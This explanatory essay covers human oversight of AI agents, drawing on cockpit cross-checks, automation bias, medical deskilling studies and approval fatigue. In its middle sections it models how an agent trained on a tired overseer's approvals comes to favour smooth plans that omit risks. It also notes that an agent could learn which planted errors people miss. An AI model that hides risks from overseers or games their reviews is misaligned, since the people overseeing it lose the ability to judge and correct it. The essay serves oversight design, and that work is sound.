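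Because the same speeds exist in several places, the crew has several chances to catch a mistake. If the flying pilot hears 152 as 142, repeating it aloud exposes the error. If one pilot misplaces a bug, the two dials disagree. But if the first pilot opened the wrong card, both dials match each other and the card, so all these checks pass. The crew can catch this error only by comparing the weight shown on the card with the weight display, which is easy because the card normally sits a few inches below the display.

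Suppose crews open the wrong card on 1 landing in 500, and the second pilot catches the error 90% of the time by checking the weight display. The error then goes uncaught on 1 landing in 5,000. If the pilots only compared their dials with each other, the rate would stay at 1 in 500, however often they did it.

Hutchins based his account on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights he observed, and he deliberately simplified the procedure. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, but he didn't measure how many errors the cross-checks caught. The cockpit is also an easy case in one respect, because an airspeed dial isn't rewarded for a pilot's approval.

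### Trusting a notebook and trusting an optimizer

Otto and his notebook are another lasting arrangement between a person and a tool. Clark's later work gives conditions, known as "trust and glue", that a resource outside the head must meet to count as part of someone's mind. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, lists the three main ones:

- Reliability: the resource is there when the person needs it, and they typically use it.
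- Trustworthiness: they accept what it tells them more or less automatically, usually without scrutiny.
- Accessibility: they can easily get the information out.

The philosopher Richard Heersmink treats the integration of a person and a tool as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how much information flows each way, how reliable and durable the link is, how much the person trusts the tool, how easily they use it and understand what it provides, how closely it fits them as an individual, and how much it changes their abilities. Otto's notebook would score high on most of these, while a borrowed street map would score low.

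Automatic trust makes sense for Otto's notebook, whose contents don't depend on his approval, but it is a bad quality in somebody who oversees a system trained on their approval. If Priya accepted her assistant's comments as readily as Otto accepts an address, the assistant might well count as part of her mind. However, her ratings would be the same whatever it wrote, so they would fail the half of the mutual manipulability test that requires the judgment to respond to the system.

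Oliveira proposes a fourth condition, *maintainability*. The person has to keep reassessing whether the resource meets the other three, and stop using it if it doesn't. Otherwise, Otto's good reasons for trusting the notebook on the first day would have to justify trusting it forever. Oliveira adds that an AI system must be subordinate to the person by design and have an off switch before anyone comes to depend on it.

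Taken literally, constant reassessment conflicts with the second condition, because Otto can't accept an address automatically and scrutinize it at the same time. But he could trust the notebook from day to day and compare a few entries with a city map every month. Like the weight display in the cockpit, the map has to be a separate source.

One of Oliveira's reviewers asked what would happen if the AI did the reassessing. Oliveira points to the subordination and the off switch, but these don't cover a person who has the switch and can no longer tell when to use it.

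### Automation bias, attention and skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of doctors who use AI. Doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong suggestions misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Most of this evidence comes from small or non-randomized studies.

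The larger trials in the review are more encouraging. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. People can also underuse good advice. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Attention is a separate problem, because oversight often means long periods of passive watching, which people are bad at (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people doing Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was correct, visibly broken because it failed a check, or wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, despite feeling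 highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect.

The team had previously interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Some let their attention drop on purpose because little was at stake, which seems reasonable. Others didn't notice their attention had dropped until something went wrong.

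Loss of skill is the slowest of these effects. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for taking over. Some of the best measurements come from colonoscopy. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards.

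Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
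| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything that lasted. But the trial can't exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

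Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI, and they counted different things. Together they give developers reason to treat loss of skill as a real risk and measure it, but they don't show that it always happens.

### Training on a tired overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make all of this worse, a position they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to do their own job while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating what could go wrong, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve (*approval fatigue*). Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do.

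The damage can also feed back into training. Suppose an agent can present its plans in two ways. A frank plan lists the risks and takes effort to read, while a smooth plan leaves them out. An alert overseer approves 90% of frank plans and 60% of smooth ones. A tired overseer approves 70% of frank plans, because they are hard work, and 95% of smooth ones. If the overseer is tired for a fraction $t$ of the decisions, the approval rates are

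$$\text{frank: } 0.9 - 0.2t \qquad\qquad \text{smooth: } 0.6 + 0.35t$$

At $t = 0.4$, frank plans beat smooth plans by 82% to 74%, so training on approval favours frank plans. Once $t$ passes about 0.55, training favours smooth plans. If reading smooth plans also makes the overseer less attentive, $t$ rises further and training favours them more strongly. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent knowing that the overseer is tired.

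Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Each step is plausible, since coding tools already train on whether users accept their suggestions and people rate flattering answers highly, but the paper does not show the whole loop operating in a deployed system.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, at least for a narrow task that doctors already knew how to do. Better explanations may help less than hoped, because an overseer too tired to read an agent's plan won't read an explanation of it either.

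Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, worry less about people losing particular skills than about *unstructured delegation*. People have always handed mental work to tools such as writing, and have usually reorganized their thinking around them. In unstructured delegation, they also let an AI system evaluate claims for them, with no rules about when it must give reasons, admit uncertainty or show more than one source. The paper proposes *cognitive co-regulation*, in which a person and an AI system shape each other's thinking within deliberate limits and the person keeps responsibility for goals and values.

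Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI influences people before they start to deliberate, by selecting what they see. This is a problem for any overseer who judges an agent from the agent's own reports. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and it isn't yet clear how to measure co-regulation.

### Counting what an overseer contributes

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The share of decisions that an overseer gets right is a poor guide to this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 2%, or 20, are bad:

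| Overseer | Bad actions caught | Good actions blocked | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Blocks 20 at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 96.1% |
| Reviews carefully | 15 | 30 | 96.5% |
| Blocks everything | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

The overseer who approves everything has the best record but contributes nothing. Gutoreva and colleagues take from decision theory a distinction between *reliance loss*, which comes from deferring to the machine too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from deferring in the wrong cases. The overseer who blocks at random objects exactly as often as there are bad actions, so there is no reliance loss, but there is discrimination loss because the objections almost never fall on the right actions.

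A designer should therefore count the good actions blocked as well as the bad actions caught, since blocking everything catches every bad action. If a bad action does $c$ times as much harm as blocking a good one, careful review does less harm than approving everything when $15c > 30$, or $c > 2$. At $c = 50$, approving everything does 1,000 units of harm, blocking everything does 980, and careful review does $5 \times 50 + 30 = 280$.

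The count should include only bad actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. If an automatic test would have stopped 12 of the 15 anyway, the count is three. A person is most useful when a bad action passes every automatic check, which is also when the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did worst.

### What a designer can require

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many bad actions the overseer missed. A designer can estimate the number by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches. When an overseer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. If an overseer catches 15 of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so a single batch is too small to measure one person's rate precisely. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. They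 also have to stay out of the agent's training data, or the agent could learn which errors people miss.

Dissanayake and colleagues in effect planted errors when they gave participants code with hidden defects. This revealed failures that weren't apparent from the participants' own confidence. Planted errors can therefore measure attention, but the study didn't test whether using them regularly keeps people attentive. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use records of such measurements for workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

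The overseer also needs *independent information*, which is evidence from outside the system under review. This could be the original article for a summary, or tests somebody else wrote for a program. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The coding study supports the first two, since people responded well to an obvious failed check. But information isn't always enough, because some participants in the study had evidence of the defect and misread it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

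The third requirement is a *manageable volume* of decisions, because even good information is useless if there is too much of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft has argued for sending people only uncertain or higher-impact actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the volume grows with the number of agents, and that people can stop scrutinizing decisions properly long before any failure is visible.

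In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), sending every action to a reviewer who tires let more dangerous actions through than sending only some of them. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so the result still needs to be tested on people. The Swedish screening trial involved real readers, who found more cancers with 44% less reading, but judging a scan is a much narrower task than overseeing an agent. The cockpit crew reduces its load differently, by setting the bugs while there is still time to do it carefully.

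Finally, the overseer needs a *real power to withdraw*. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether any available intervention would work in time. Without these, the person is responsible for harm they can't prevent, and everyone else wrongly believes the system is under control. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other, so adding a second person doesn't automatically provide the backup that a second pilot does. The exercises helped find gaps in the plans, but they didn't measure whether oversight reduced harm.

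Besides the ability to stop one action, this power requires a system with no incentive to avoid being stopped and an overseer who is free to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. They also want people to practise regularly without AI, because a person who can no longer do the work has to keep the system on. The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing this. After the researchers took the AI away, the doctors did about as well as before they had it. Other organizations could run a similar test by switching a system off for a planned period and measuring how well people work without it.
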